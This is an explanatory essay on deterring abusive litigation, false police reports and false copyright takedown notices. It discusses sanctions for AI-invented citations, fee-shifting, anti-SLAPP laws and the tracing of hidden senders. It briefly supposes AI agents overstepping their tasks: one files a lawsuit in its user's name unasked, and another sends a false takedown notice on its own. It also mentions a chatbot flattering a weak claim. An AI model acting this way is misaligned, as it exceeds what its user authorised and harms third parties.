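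Even without a suspension, a published order can damage a lawyer's reputation with judges and clients. A client who loses a case because of invented citations can sue for malpractice, and an insurer that pays the claim may raise the lawyer's premium or refuse to renew the policy. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, which gives the firm a reason to supervise its staff. In the deterrence model, these consequences add to S, the amount a filer stands to lose.

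Self-represented litigants have no law license to lose and usually no professional reputation in the courts, and judges tend to go easier on them. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes Oscar Brownfield, a teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma who cited fictitious cases in a lawsuit against his employer. The employer's lawyers wanted $7,000 for the time they had spent on his motion, and the judge fined him $500. Leniency makes sense for someone who didn't know that chatbots invent cases, and Brownfield had paid $1,800 for a course on the subject before he was fined. But leniency also keeps the expected penalty low for someone who does know.

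A law license doesn't guarantee good behavior, however. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla describes a lawyer who kept filing false citations even though he had every chance to stop. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, represented an online seller in a trademark case. In June 2025, another defendant's lawyer found that Feldman's brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist, and asked him to withdraw it. Feldman instead asked that lawyer to check a new draft.

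Failla ordered Feldman to show cause. His response compared legal writing to the work of ancient scribes and wrongly attributed a quotation to a court. She called a hearing and warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from checking his sources. Two weeks before the hearing, he submitted another brief that cited a made-up case.

In February 2026, Failla struck the client's papers and entered a default judgment against it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes her as writing that Feldman was "not dissuaded by Court orders or the threat of sanctions." According to Mondaq, she relied on Rule 11 and her inherent power, and also awarded legal fees after finding that Feldman had needlessly prolonged the case in bad faith.

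A client who had not written the briefs received the heaviest penalty. Rule 11 forbids fining clients for their lawyers' frivolous legal arguments, but it doesn't stop a judge from ending their case. The client can try to recover its losses by suing the lawyer for malpractice, so here too the lawyer may eventually pay. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* notes that Feldman practiced alone, so he had no partners with a reason to check his work.

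### Whether sanctions deter fabricated citations

The best-known record of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. One is *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The software developer Willison (2025), in a piece also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity from *Mata* to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

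In May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* counted 129 cases in total. By April 2026, Charlotin's database listed more than ten times as many. The latest figure is 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill AI, which consulted the database in October 2026.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous row |
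|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | – |
| April 25, 2026 | 1,352 | about 3.5 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 4.7 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is still rising, but the rate of additions has increased only slightly since April 2026. The problem may be leveling off, or one person may be unable to add cases much faster.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) argue in *Who Checks the Citations?* that neither better models nor sanctions have corrected the problem of invented citations. They gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false ones fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The test doesn't cover models released in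 2026. The paper also counts more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, but that count includes Charlotin's data, so it doesn't independently confirm the trend.

The count can rise even if sanctions are working. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year and 5% contain invented cases, and two years later they file 100,000 and 1% do. The number of bad briefs has doubled from 500 to 1,000, even though the rate fell by 80%. Better detection has probably raised the count too, because opponents and judges now know to look for false citations and have software to help them. Conversely, if judges tire of writing about false citations, the database will grow more slowly even if filings haven't improved.

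Researchers could get better evidence by checking a random sample of filings, whether or not a judge had noticed anything wrong, and comparing the error rate with that of unedited chatbot output. If the rates were similar, people would not be checking the output before filing it, and the threat of sanctions would not be working. Researchers could also compare judges. Federal courts usually assign cases at random, so if litigants who came before strict judges later filed fewer false citations than those who came before lenient ones, the sanctions would be the likely reason. This would show the effect on people whom judges had punished, but not on others who had heard about the punishment.

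Even a good study of false citations would measure how well sanctions deter carelessness more than how well they deter harassment. A filer who cites false cases can have a genuine dispute, as Brownfield seems to have had with his employer, and a malicious complaint can cite every case correctly.

### False names and unread papers

Rule 11 works fairly well against named filers who use AI. The court knows the filer's real name and doesn't need to prove a guilty state of mind, because filing a chatbot's brief without reading it already violates the duty of reasonable inquiry. Jarbou did not have to decide whether Kimmel had used AI, and she wrote that it would have been worse if he had made up the cases himself.

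A filer with no money can ignore a fine, but a court can still strike his papers or dismiss his case. *Judge Strikes 4 Filings After Repeated Errors, 'Factitious Citations'* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Michigan struck four filings by self-represented litigants after warnings and earlier sanctions had not stopped them. Dismissal matters less to a harasser than to someone who wants to win, because the harasser has already made the other side pay for a defense. The larger weakness is the staff time that sanctions take, because Rule 11 requires notice, a chance to respond and a written explanation for each one, however many bad filings arrive.

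When the operator is hidden, the court can't identify the person behind the signature. An invented plaintiff can't certify a filing or pay a fine. If the operator has stolen a real person's name, the order to show cause goes to someone who knows nothing about the case and must convince the judge of that. The court can still dismiss the lawsuit when no one answers its order, which spares the target a long case, but it can't deter the operator without finding them first. Even then, Rule 11 applies only to lawyers, law firms and parties, so the court might have to use its inherent power to sanction an operator who is officially none of these.

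No one knows how courts would treat a filing that an AI agent made on its own. Rule 11 requires a lawyer or a party to sign personally, and the drafting committee said the signer cannot delegate that responsibility. A user who told an agent to handle a lawsuit could therefore have trouble blaming the software for a filing the user never read. A user who gave the agent an unrelated task and had no idea it might sue would be harder to hold responsible. The court could treat the filing as unsigned and strike it, but it might find that no one had certified the filing and so no one could be sanctioned under the rule. Whether the company that built the agent is liable is a separate question.

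## Making the loser pay the other side's legal costs

A fine under Rule 11 normally goes to the court, so the target of a harassing lawsuit can win and still owe her own lawyer thousands of dollars. Fee-shifting rules make one side, usually the loser, pay some or all of the other side's legal costs. If the target collects, she recovers part of what the suit cost her, and the harasser loses money.

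### How each rule changes the decision to sue

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers no matter who wins. Under the English rule, which most Western countries follow in some form, the loser also pays the winner's reasonable costs. One-way rules let only one side recover its costs if it wins. In *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, a survey of the economic research, Katz (1998) notes that many US civil rights, consumer and antitrust laws let a winning plaintiff recover fees but not a winning defendant. Anti-SLAPP laws mostly favor the defendant.

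Katz considers a plaintiff who claims an amount A and has a chance w of winning, in a case where each side would spend L. Under the American rule, the plaintiff comes out ahead on average if wA > L. Under the English rule, he pays nothing if he wins and both sides' costs if he loses, so he comes out ahead on average if wA > (1 − w)2L.

The table extends this reasoning to one-way rules and to a plaintiff who spends very little. It shows the lowest chance of winning at which suing makes financial sense if the defendant would spend $20,000.

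| Rule | $100,000 claim, plaintiff spends $20,000 | $10,000 claim, plaintiff spends $20,000 | $100,000 claim, plaintiff spends $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 20% | Never | 0.5% |
| English | 29% | 80% | 17% |
| One-way, for plaintiffs | 17% | 67% | 0.5% |
| One-way, for defendants | 33% | Never | 17% |

The English rule discourages claims that are unlikely to succeed and makes small, strong claims worth bringing. The last column roughly represents a self-represented plaintiff who drafts with a chatbot. Under the American rule, he has a financial reason to sue on almost any chance of winning. Under the English rule, he still needs a 17% chance of winning to justify suing, because cheap drafting doesn't reduce the defendant's $20,000 bill, which the plaintiff must pay if he loses.

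These thresholds don't apply to a harasser, who may sue even with no chance of winning. For him, an order to pay the other side's costs is one more penalty, and it deters him only if he expects to pay it.

Fee-shifting also gives targets a reason to fight. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, the target pays a $180 settlement because defending the case would cost her $200. If she could recover the $200, she would refuse to settle, and the plaintiff would gain nothing by filing. Katz cautions that this works when both sides know the claim is baseless, but that the target may still settle if only a trial can reveal that.

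The English rule can make each case more expensive, however. A litigant who is 75% sure of winning expects to bear only $250 of every extra $1,000 he spends, because the other side pays if he wins. *Assessing the Effects of a "Loser Pays" Rule* (Gryphon, 2011) argues that much legal spending forces the opponent to respond, and that a litigant who may have to pay for that response will be more careful. This matters for plaintiffs who can draft ten motions in 20 minutes, since the other side's lawyers still have to answer all ten.

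### An anti-SLAPP motion step by step

Anti-SLAPP laws combine fee-shifting with a way to end the case early. Many recent US laws follow the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model law that states can adopt with changes. Under the model text:

1. The defendant files a special motion, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. She has to show that the suit concerns protected activity, such as speech on a matter of public concern.
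2. The motion halts most of the case, including discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The judge can allow limited discovery if the motion requires it, and normally holds a hearing within 60 days.
3. The plaintiff has to produce enough evidence on every element of his claim to win if a jury believed it. Even if he does, the defendant can still win the motion by showing that the claim fails in law or that there is no real factual dispute to try.
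4. If she wins, the judge must dismiss the claim and order the plaintiff to pay her reasonable legal fees and expenses. If she loses, she can appeal immediately. She owes the plaintiff's fees only if her motion was frivolous or she filed it solely to cause delay.

A developer who sued a resident over her speech at a planning meeting would therefore need evidence for his claim within months, before he could demand her emails. Once she had filed her motion, he also couldn't avoid paying her legal costs by dropping the suit, whereas Rule 11 would give him 21 days to drop it without penalty. But she would still have to find a lawyer and either pay for the motion up front or persuade the lawyer to wait for the award.

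Early decisions have a constitutional limit. *Latest Developments*, a legal tracker from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), reports that in 2015 Washington's supreme court struck down the state's 2010 anti-SLAPP law because it let judges decide factual questions in non-frivolous cases, which violated the right to a jury trial. Washington's replacement law uses the ordinary tests for ending a case without a trial but applies them sooner. A malicious plaintiff with some evidence and a real factual dispute can therefore survive an anti-SLAPP motion.

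### Where these laws apply

In July 2026, Missouri became the seventeenth state to adopt a version of the uniform act, according to RCFP. News/Media Alliance's *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model* counts 40 states with some kind of anti-SLAPP law. Some of these laws are much weaker than the uniform act. Virginia's, for example, makes fee awards optional and creates no special early procedure.

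Congress has never passed a federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply to state-law claims, such as libel, in federal court. RCFP lists five circuits that have refused to apply them, while the First Circuit has applied Maine's. The Ninth Circuit has long applied California's law, but in 2025 it ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion, and four of its judges wanted to stop applying the law altogether. State anti-SLAPP laws would also do little about much of the growth Shah and Levy found, because many of the new federal cases involve civil rights or employment discrimination claims, often under federal law.

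The European Union's Directive 2024/1069 is known as the Daphne Law, after the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. She was facing 48 abusive legal actions when she was murdered in 2017, according to Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive*. The directive requires member states to let courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and claimants must substantiate their claims. Courts must also be able to demand security for costs, award the defendant's full legal costs unless they are excessive, and penalize abusive claimants.

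eucrim's *Spotlight Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* notes that the directive covers only civil and commercial cases with cross-border implications. The EU has this limit because it relied on its treaty power over cross-border judicial cooperation, as University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* explains. A purely local suit, such as a German landlord suing his German tenant over a local dispute, falls outside it unless national law goes further.

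States had until May 7, 2026 to comply with the EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive. Van Houtert and Pasqua (2026), in *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, list laws in force by then in France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden, and a final act in Cyprus. Hungary had apparently not started, and the Dutch bill covered only security for costs. Agence Europe ran a headline that no state had met the deadline, which conflicts with this list. The article cited a letter from press organizations calling implementation "alarming and incomplete," so part of the disagreement may be over whether the new laws are adequate. In July, the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Spain and Italy, for failing to report complete measures, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive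 Transposition* (2026).

The United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 covers only suits that restrain speech about economic crime, such as fraud or money laundering, and involve conduct meant to harass the defendant or run up her costs. The Act calls for court rules that let a judge strike out such a claim unless the claimant shows that it will probably succeed. The defendant would not have to pay the claimant's costs unless her own misconduct justified it. These provisions would usually not help a restaurant critic or a patient who reviews a doctor.

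### What happened in Florida and Alaska

The best evidence on loser-pays rules comes from Florida, which applied one to medical malpractice cases from 1980 to 1985. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared insurers' records of claims filed before, during and after those years. Gryphon reports their main results.

| Outcome | American rule | Loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs who dropped their claims | 44% | 54% |
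| Claims that went to trial | 11% | 6% |
| Average settlement | $73,786 | $94,489 |
| Settlements under $10,000 | 49% | under 37% |
| Average trial award | $25,190 | $69,390 |

Plaintiffs who went to trial also won more often. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, conclude that the remaining claims were stronger. Katz notes that they also considered whether higher legal costs had driven away people with small injuries, whether or not their claims were good. The fall in small settlements fits either explanation.

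Total legal spending rose under the rule because defendants spent much more on each case, even though fewer claims went to trial. Doctors often couldn't collect from plaintiffs who had no money, and the law exempted insolvent plaintiffs. One doctor who lost had to pay his opponent's lawyers millions. The state medical association, which had lobbied for the rule, then helped get it repealed.

Malpractice plaintiffs mostly want compensation, and lawyers working for a share of the winnings have their own reasons to drop weak cases. The Florida results therefore show that loser-pays can discourage weak claims for money, but they are less informative about people who sue to cause harm.

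Alaska has had a loser-pays rule since 1900, but most lawyers surveyed there thought it did little to reduce frivolous suits, because the people who bring them usually have emotional rather than financial motives. Gryphon, who favors loser-pays, objects that lawyers reserve the word "frivolous" for outlandish claims. She points to interviews suggesting that the rule discouraged middle-income plaintiffs from bringing weak cases. Alaska's rule is also mild, since a winning defendant recovers only 30% of her legal fees after a trial and 20% if the case ends earlier.

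The case for anti-SLAPP laws rests more on reasoning and individual accounts than on measurement. Counting successful motions would miss the suits never filed and the critics who stayed silent. States adopted the uniform act at different times between 2021 and 2026, so researchers could compare defamation suits against individuals before and after a state adopted it, and use states that had not yet changed their laws as a control group.

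### Khan v Aldi

Sadnan Khan, a former Aldi store assistant, brought an unfair dismissal claim before Australia's Fair Work Commission in 2026, although he had worked three days less than the required six months. Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* reports that he filed an AI-generated application on the evening of his dismissal. Two days later the Commission told him it had no power to hear the case. According to CCIWA's *FWC makes stance on AI use in claims*, Deputy President Easton then wrote to him twice, warning that he might have to pay Aldi's costs. Khan replied with two more AI-generated submissions that relied on the wrong termination date, then conceded at the hearing.

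Easton ordered the worker to pay A$1,230 toward Aldi's costs. HRD's *Worker who used AI in 'hopeless' claim* quotes Easton calling this a "very rare step." Parties before the Fair Work Commission normally pay their own costs, with exceptions for claims with no reasonable prospects and for unreasonable conduct. In *Vivek Singha v Metal Manufactures Pty Limited* (2025), the Commission had already awarded costs against a man who earned too much to qualify and persisted after it pointed him to the relevant cases.

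Rare awards of this size are a weak deterrent. If one hopeless claim in 100 led to an order like Khan's, the expected cost of filing one would be about A$12. Ashurst, a law firm, urges employers to seek costs orders more often against people who use AI to pursue claims they can't win. That would be a stronger deterrent, but the Commission would have to hear and decide each request. It would also need to distinguish Khan from workers who use AI to pursue sound claims. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* mentions a university lecturer who had used AI to win his case against his employer the week before.

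### Four claimants and a $50,000 defense

Suppose a target spends $50,000 defeating an abusive lawsuit and the court orders the claimant to pay it all. That assumption is generous, because courts usually award only the costs they consider reasonable. Even a full award wouldn't compensate her for lost time or sleep.

| Claimant | What the claimant stands to lose | What the target recovers |
|---|---|---|
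| Wealthy person | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Poor person with $2,000 | At most $2,000 | At most $2,000, less the cost of collecting it |
| Shell company with $100 | $100, unless the court can reach its owner | $100 or less |
| Fictitious person | Nothing | Nothing |

Having to pay the other side's legal costs may not deter a wealthy claimant. If silencing a critic is worth $200,000 to him, he will accept a $50,000 award against him. The award still helps the critic because she gets her money back, and the prospect of an award may make it easier for her to hire a lawyer.

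A shell company has almost no assets or business of its own, so its owner can sue through it while keeping his money elsewhere. Recovering legal costs from the owner requires identifying him first. English courts can then sometimes order the person who funded and controlled the lawsuit to pay, under the same section 51 that allows wasted costs orders. In the United States, a court may have to disregard the legal separation between company and owner, which usually requires more than proof that the company lacks assets.

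The fictitious claimant stands in for a hidden operator, and the operator's wealth doesn't affect the costs award. Early dismissal still limits what the target spends.

A court can make an ordinary costs order against a real person who loses a suit without proof of a guilty state of mind. This could matter if an AI agent filed the suit in its user's name, though the user might still argue that they never authorized it and were not truly a party.

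### Taking the money first

Security for costs avoids the problem of collecting an award later. The defendant asks the court to make the claimant deposit money or provide a guarantee, and the court can halt the case until the claimant does. If the claimant doesn't comply, the court can dismiss the claim. A claimant who deposits money gets it back if he wins, and the defendant is paid from it if he loses.

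If the court required $50,000 in security, the shell company's owner would have to provide the money or abandon the case. A hidden operator would face the same choice, and the payment could leave a financial trail. The target still pays for the application and for any work she does before the court decides it. The remedy also matters less under the American rule, because there is usually no fee award to secure.

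English courts can order security for costs only in certain situations, such as when the claimant is a company that probably couldn't pay the defendant's costs, or when the claimant gave a false address or took steps to put assets out of reach. An individual's poverty is not enough by itself, because otherwise a rich defendant could block any poor person's claim by hiring expensive lawyers.

Gryphon proposes a much broader requirement. Every plaintiff would have to prove within 90 days of filing a claim for money that they could pay a costs award, or the court would dismiss the case. Plaintiffs without savings could buy insurance, and their lawyers could advance the premium. Insurers would refuse hopeless claims before defendants had spent much. But an insurer might also refuse a good claim that was unusual or hard to investigate, and the plaintiff would have no way to continue.

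### The risk to honest claimants

The main objection to loser-pays is that it deters people with good cases. Suppose a worker has a 75% chance of winning $30,000, and each side would spend $20,000 on lawyers. On average, suing leaves her $12,500 better off under the English rule and only $2,500 better off under the American rule. But under the English rule she has a one-in-four chance of owing $40,000 for both sides' lawyers. If she has $15,000 in savings, she may reasonably drop the claim or accept a poor settlement. Someone with no savings has less to fear from an order to pay costs, so the rule can deter a careful person of modest means more than a harasser with nothing to collect.

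One-way fee rules can protect a worker with a genuine claim while still letting the target of an abusive suit recover costs. In US civil rights cases, a winning plaintiff normally recovers fees, while a winning defendant recovers them only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation, under *Christiansburg Garment v. EEOC* (1978). In England, people who lose personal injury claims usually don't have to pay the defendant's costs out of their own pockets, but they lose that protection if they were fundamentally dishonest or the court struck out the claim as an abuse. Anti-SLAPP laws limit the risk to plaintiffs by shifting fees only in suits over protected speech where the plaintiff can't show a viable case.

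Katz finds a stronger case for shifting fees only after a lopsided defeat than for a general loser-pays rule. A person who loses badly is more likely to have known that the claim was weak, though this is less certain if they relied on a chatbot that praised it. Warnings like those Khan received help in such cases because they give an honest claimant a chance to stop before the costs grow.

### Complaints to regulators and police

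Fee-shifting rarely applies to abusive complaints made outside court. When a licensing board clears a doctor, it usually has no power to make the person who complained pay her legal costs. A police report has no opposing party, so there is no winner to reimburse. The target may be able to sue the complainant separately, but she would have to pay for that lawsuit too.

Anti-SLAPP laws can make it riskier for a doctor to sue over a false report. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2666*, a bill to adopt the uniform act, allows the special motion when someone is sued over a communication in a governmental proceeding. This protects a patient who honestly reports a dangerous doctor. But a person who made a false report could file the same motion, and if the doctor couldn't produce enough evidence at that early stage, she might have to pay that person's legal fees as well as her own.

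## Penalties for false reports and false notices

Legislators have made it a crime to lie to the police or to a government agency, and US copyright law lets people sue over a false takedown notice. These laws cover false police reports and takedown notices, which fee-shifting does not. Penalties can reach life in prison for some hoaxes that get someone killed. But nearly all the penalties require proof that the sender knew the statement was false, and someone has to find the sender first.

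### Why these channels are easy to abuse

A lawsuit normally requires a filing fee, but calling the police or sending a takedown notice is free. The caller can give a false name, and the institution usually has to act before it can check the story. A dispatcher who hears that a gunman is holding hostages can't wait for proof. Some US states have stopped accepting anonymous reports of child abuse, but an emergency line can't easily turn away a caller who won't give a name.

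Online platforms have a different reason to act quickly on copyright complaints. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a company that hosts or links to other people's material avoids liability for infringement if it promptly removes whatever a valid notice identifies. A notice is valid if it contains a signature, contact details, the copyrighted work, the material to be removed, and two statements about the sender's belief and authority. On the web form that Google (2023) described in a lawsuit over false notices, the signature is a typed name that must match the name at the top of the form. Google receives notices against more than 600 million web addresses a year and says it often has to rely on what senders tell it.

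If a platform removes someone's material, that person can send a counter-notice. The platform must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant sues. A false notice can therefore keep a lawful video offline for two weeks even if its owner objects immediately.

The counter-notice must also identify its sender, and the claimant can see it. A harasser who files a notice under a false name can therefore learn the target's real name. EFF (2019), a digital rights group, describes a YouTube user who answered a false notice. Soon afterwards, a hoax emergency call sent armed police to his home. YouTube suspected that the man behind the notice had taken the address from the counter-notice.

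### Crimes of false reporting

The main US law on lying to the government, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years. The law covers a false complaint to a federal agency but usually not one to a state licensing board or a city police department. It also exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in their own case, though a harasser who lies in a lawsuit may face Rule 11 sanctions, or a perjury charge if he lied under oath.

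A 2004 law on hoaxes, § 1038, fits swatting better. Swatting is reporting a fake emergency so that armed police go to someone's home. The law applies to a person who intends to convey false information that others might reasonably believe, if the information describes certain serious crimes. These include bombings, terrorism, chemical weapons and some firearms offenses, but not ordinary murder, so a caller who falsely confesses to stabbing his wife may not be covered.

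The maximum sentence is five years, rising to 20 if someone is seriously injured and to life if someone dies. The court must also order the offender to repay state and local governments for the emergency response, but this repayment does not compensate the people whose house the police entered for their fear.

Few people face charges under the hoax law. TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that tracks federal prosecutions, counted 18 prosecutions and four convictions in the first half of fiscal 2026. It counted 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions under § 1001, but those include cases about every kind of lie to the federal government. The hoax count excludes some swatting cases, because prosecutors can use other laws, such as the ban on interstate threats. TRAC doesn't count hoaxes, so its figures don't give the share that led to charges.

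In England and Wales, section 5(2) of the Criminal Law Act 1967 makes it an offence to waste police time by knowingly making a false report of a crime or a danger. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, and prosecution requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Figures given to the UK Parliament show 60 prosecutions, 44 convictions and 134 cautions (formal warnings) in 1996.

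None of these laws punishes an honest mistake. A neighbor who sees a man climbing through a window and mistakenly reports a burglary commits no crime. If such mistakes were crimes, people would be afraid to call.

### The claim for a false copyright notice

The sender of a takedown notice states under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. The claim that the material infringes is a statement of good-faith belief. A company that owns the copyright in photographs used in a critical review can therefore demand the review's removal without committing perjury, even if it knows the review is lawful, though an impostor who claims to represent the company would commit perjury.

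Under Section 512(f) of the Copyright Act, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees. The person whose material was removed, the platform and the real copyright owner can all sue. But they can sue only if the platform relied on the false statement and removed something, so a sender owes no damages for notices that the platform rejects.

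Victims of false notices can rarely recover enough money to justify a lawsuit. Copyright owners can claim fixed amounts, called statutory damages, without proving a loss, but EFF points out that victims of false notices have to prove how much harm they suffered, which small creators can seldom afford to do.

### What the sender has to believe

The word "knowingly" is the larger obstacle. The leading case is *Rossi v. MPAA* (2004). Michael Rossi ran a website that he called an "online magazine" with a directory of movie sites, according to Mondaq. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade group, alleged in a notice that his site infringed its members' copyrights, but it hadn't tried to download a film from the site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with the MPAA. The court said a plaintiff has to show "some actual knowledge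 of misrepresentation," a phrase that *The Truth and the “truthiness” About Knowing Material Misrepresentations* quotes with approval.

An honest belief is therefore a complete defense, however unreasonable. A man who sends a notice because he believes a chatbot that told him a bad review infringes his copyright isn't liable under *Rossi*, though a judge could fine him under Rule 11 if he filed a lawsuit on the same advice.

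The Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016) added a duty but kept this standard. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her children dancing to a Prince song. Universal managed Prince's copyrights, and an assistant there searched YouTube every day for Prince's songs. He put the video on a list of more than 200 for removal. Universal had instructed him to check whether the song was the focus of a video, but its guidelines didn't mention fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Lenz found a lawyer who worked for free, and YouTube restored the video about six weeks after removing it.

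The court held that fair use is legal, so a sender must consider it before claiming that a use is unlawful. But a jury would decide only whether Universal honestly believed the video was not fair use, not whether that belief was correct or reasonable. Lenz could also have won by proving willful blindness, meaning that Universal had deliberately avoided learning whether the video was fair use. But she couldn't show, as that required, that Universal believed there was a high probability of fair use.

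Judge Milan Smith disagreed with that part. He thought a sender who makes a claim while knowing that he has no idea whether it is true is knowingly misrepresenting something. Universal had never considered fair use, so he would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. Techdirt's *Big, Confusing Mess Of A Fair Use Decision Over DMCA Takedowns* criticized the earlier, 2015 version of the opinion on related grounds, arguing that a duty to consider fair use means little if the sender doesn't have to investigate and can rely on any sincere belief.

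EFF's *Lenz v. Universal* reports that the two sides resolved the dispute after more than ten years of litigation, so no jury decided what Universal believed.

### When software sends the notice

Copyright owners were using software to find and report infringement long before people drafted lawsuits with chatbots. The 2015 *Lenz* opinion briefly addressed the practice. *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court as saying that algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large amounts of material. The court cited an earlier decision in *Hotfile*, whose judge knew of no ruling that required a human to review each notice. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016), the court imagined software screening material first and people reviewing whatever remained. The court removed the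 passage when it amended the opinion in 2016, which left open whether automated review is enough.

A program that matches songs doesn't believe anything, so a court would have to ask what the people running it believed. They might say that they trusted the program in general and therefore believed each notice it sent. If a court accepted that, they wouldn't be liable for the program's individual mistakes. A victim could reply that a program that never considers fair use doesn't meet the duty in *Lenz*, and that its owner knows this.

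Suppose a company's program sends 100,000 notices, and the company knows from experience that 30% are wrong. It knows it is making about 30,000 false claims, but not which ones. For any single notice, a 30% chance of error is probably not the "high probability" that willful blindness requires. Under the majority's approach in *Lenz*, the company could escape liability for all 30,000. Judge Smith's approach would make it much easier to hold the company liable, because the company knows it hasn't established whether any particular claim is true.

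If a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to improve the restaurant's online reputation, and the agent decided by itself to send a notice, the owner could truthfully say that he had made no statement to anyone. A false-report charge against him would have the same problem, unless he had intended the agent to lie or knew that it would.

The knowledge requirement gives little protection to a hidden operator who invents a company and claims copyright in its name, because he knows he is lying. The obstacle to penalizing him is tracing the false notice to him.

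### How many notices are wrong

The best-known measurement, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), predates language models. It examined a large sample of mostly automated notices. TorrentFreak reported the main result under the headline *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. "Questionable" is broader than false and includes badly formatted notices, as well as complaints about sites that no longer existed or uses that might have been fair.

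Urban and colleagues found mistakes by both software and people, and Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders did worse on average. Errors in automated notices mostly involved identifying the wrong work, while notices from smaller copyright owners more often had a problem with the claim itself, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. Karaganis's main concern about automation was that it had produced more notices than people could meaningfully review.

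Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects to applying the figure to all takedown requests, because the sample came from a database made up mostly of notices sent to Google. That is a fair objection to the headlines. The figure is also a decade old and measures error, most of which was probably careless rather than malicious, so it can't show how common harassment by takedown notice is now.

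Deliberate abuse can affect many web addresses and still be a tiny share of the total. Google's 2023 lawsuit concerned false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses over several years, equal to about 0.02% of the addresses Google receives notices about in a single year.

### What it took to find four senders

Four cases from the past decade show how investigators identified someone who had hidden behind false names, and what happened next.

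| Sender | What he sent | Main dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Filion | Over 375 hoax and threat calls | Calls from August 2022 to January 2024, sentence in February 2025 | 48 months in prison |
| Christopher Brady | Dozens of takedown notices | Lawsuit in August 2019, settlement in October 2019 | $25,000 and an injunction |
| Nicholas Minor | 96 takedown notices | Notices in early 2022, judgment in 2024 | $8.1 million and an injunction |
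| Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien | Thousands of notices against more than 117,000 addresses | Lawsuit in November 2023, judgment in September 2024 | Injunction only |

Filion, a California teenager, called in bomb threats and mass shootings at schools, religious institutions and private homes across the United States. The Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* says he gave false names, made the calls partly for fun, and advertised swatting for a fee on social media. The FBI and the Secret Service investigated, with help from six state and local agencies. The television station WPTV reported that he was 16 when he made most of the calls.

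The Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls* reports that the teenager pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats, each with a five-year maximum sentence. Four counts amount to about 1% of his calls. The department told victims that it couldn't charge every call "due to the volume of offenses." His sentence works out to about four days in prison per call.

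Brady's notices were part of an extortion scheme. He claimed to own videos by well-known Minecraft players and demanded $150 to $300 through PayPal, or less in bitcoin, according to Engadget (2019). The players could have lost their channels after a third complaint. Tubefilter reports that he used at least 15 identities. YouTube said it had spent "substantial" sums investigating and stopping him. It probably spent more than the $25,000 he agreed to pay, which it promised to donate to a nonprofit. He settled quickly, but only after YouTube had identified him.

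Minor's case is the clearest example of how investigators can trace a false name. He was a fan of Bungie's video game *Destiny 2*. After Bungie had some of his uploads removed, he opened accounts that impersonated its copyright agent and sent false notices against other fans' videos, and even against Bungie's own. Bungie sued in March 2022 without knowing who he was.

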